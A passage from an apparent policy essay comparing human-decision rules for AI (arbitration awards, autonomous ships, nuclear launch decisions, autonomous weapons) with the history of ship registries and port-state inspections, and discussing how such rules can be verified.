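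Until courts settle whether an arbitration award made by AI alone is enforceable, a cautious company will pay for a human signature, because an unenforceable award is worth very little. The American Arbitration Association's service, in which a human finalises the AI's draft, avoids most of this difficulty if the parties have agreed to it. Competition therefore supports the formal requirement for a human arbitrator, though it gives companies no reason to pay for more than a brief review.

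### What happened to ships' crews

Shipping companies have been able to choose their regulator for about a century. A ship mostly follows the law of the country where its owner registers it, including the law on crewing. Panama began attracting foreign owners in the 1920s and Liberia in 1948. Both let owners hire crews from anywhere, which cut wages sharply. By the late 1960s Liberia had the world's largest merchant fleet. Traditional maritime countries then loosened their own rules to keep ships. In 1987 Norway opened a second register whose ships could employ foreign sailors at home-country wages. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity.

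Shipping disasters prompted governments to agree on minimum standards. The Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and a 1978 convention set minimum training and qualifications for officers and crew. In the same year, another Liberian-registered tanker, the Amoco Cadiz, broke up off Brittany. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones.

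Port inspections worked because they removed much of the benefit of choosing a lax register. An owner can register a ship in any country but still has to unload where the customers are. The training convention also bars port authorities from giving better treatment to ships from countries that haven't joined it, so staying out gives a register no advantage.

The minimum standards restored some things better than others. Officers everywhere need recognised certificates, and crews must have at least ten hours' rest in any 24. But governments did not restore the old link between a ship's nationality and its crew's, and each register still approves the minimum crew for its own ships. Rest is also much harder to inspect than a certificate. In 2020, researchers at the World Maritime University described "a culture of adjustment" in which crews routinely altered their records to show enough rest.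 A human-decision rule has the same weakness, because it is much easier to check that someone signed a decision than that they read the material behind it.

Shipping regulators are now writing a human-decision rule. In 2023, a working group at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, though the master need not be on board.

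### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", although rival governments have no way to inspect each other's military software. The statement is a political commitment with no legal force, inspections or penalties. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of it.

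The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could let AI assess a warning, rank the possible responses and recommend one to a president who had a few minutes to choose. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A military could automate his job and still truthfully claim that a human controlled the launch.

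Compliance is almost impossible to check from outside, because satellite images can show missile silos but not who, or what, authorises a launch. The United States and Russia accepted a similar problem in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Neither could verify the change, and either could have reversed it within minutes. The two countries could at least explain their launch procedures to each other or let visiting officers watch an exercise, although each would worry about revealing weaknesses.

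The promise may hold anyway because states give up little by keeping it. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, whatever their rivals do, so each side values the rule more than the advantage it could gain by dropping it. That could change if one government came to fear an attack fast enough to kill its leaders before they could respond.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

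The advantage of dropping human approval is much larger in conventional combat, where waiting for it can lose a battle. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

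For now, the decision commits governments only to work on a text, not to withdraw any weapon or put a human in charge of one. The conference works by consensus, so any major military power can block a strict rule or insist on vague wording. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige a person to approve each target.

Checking compliance would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Weapons could keep a tamper-resistant log of who approved each strike and when, which inspectors could examine after an alleged violation. A government could refuse to hand over the log, but its enemy might recover the software from a crashed drone. Even an accurate log might show only that an operator pressed a button two seconds after a target appeared, and the experts in Geneva would have to decide whether that counts as human control.
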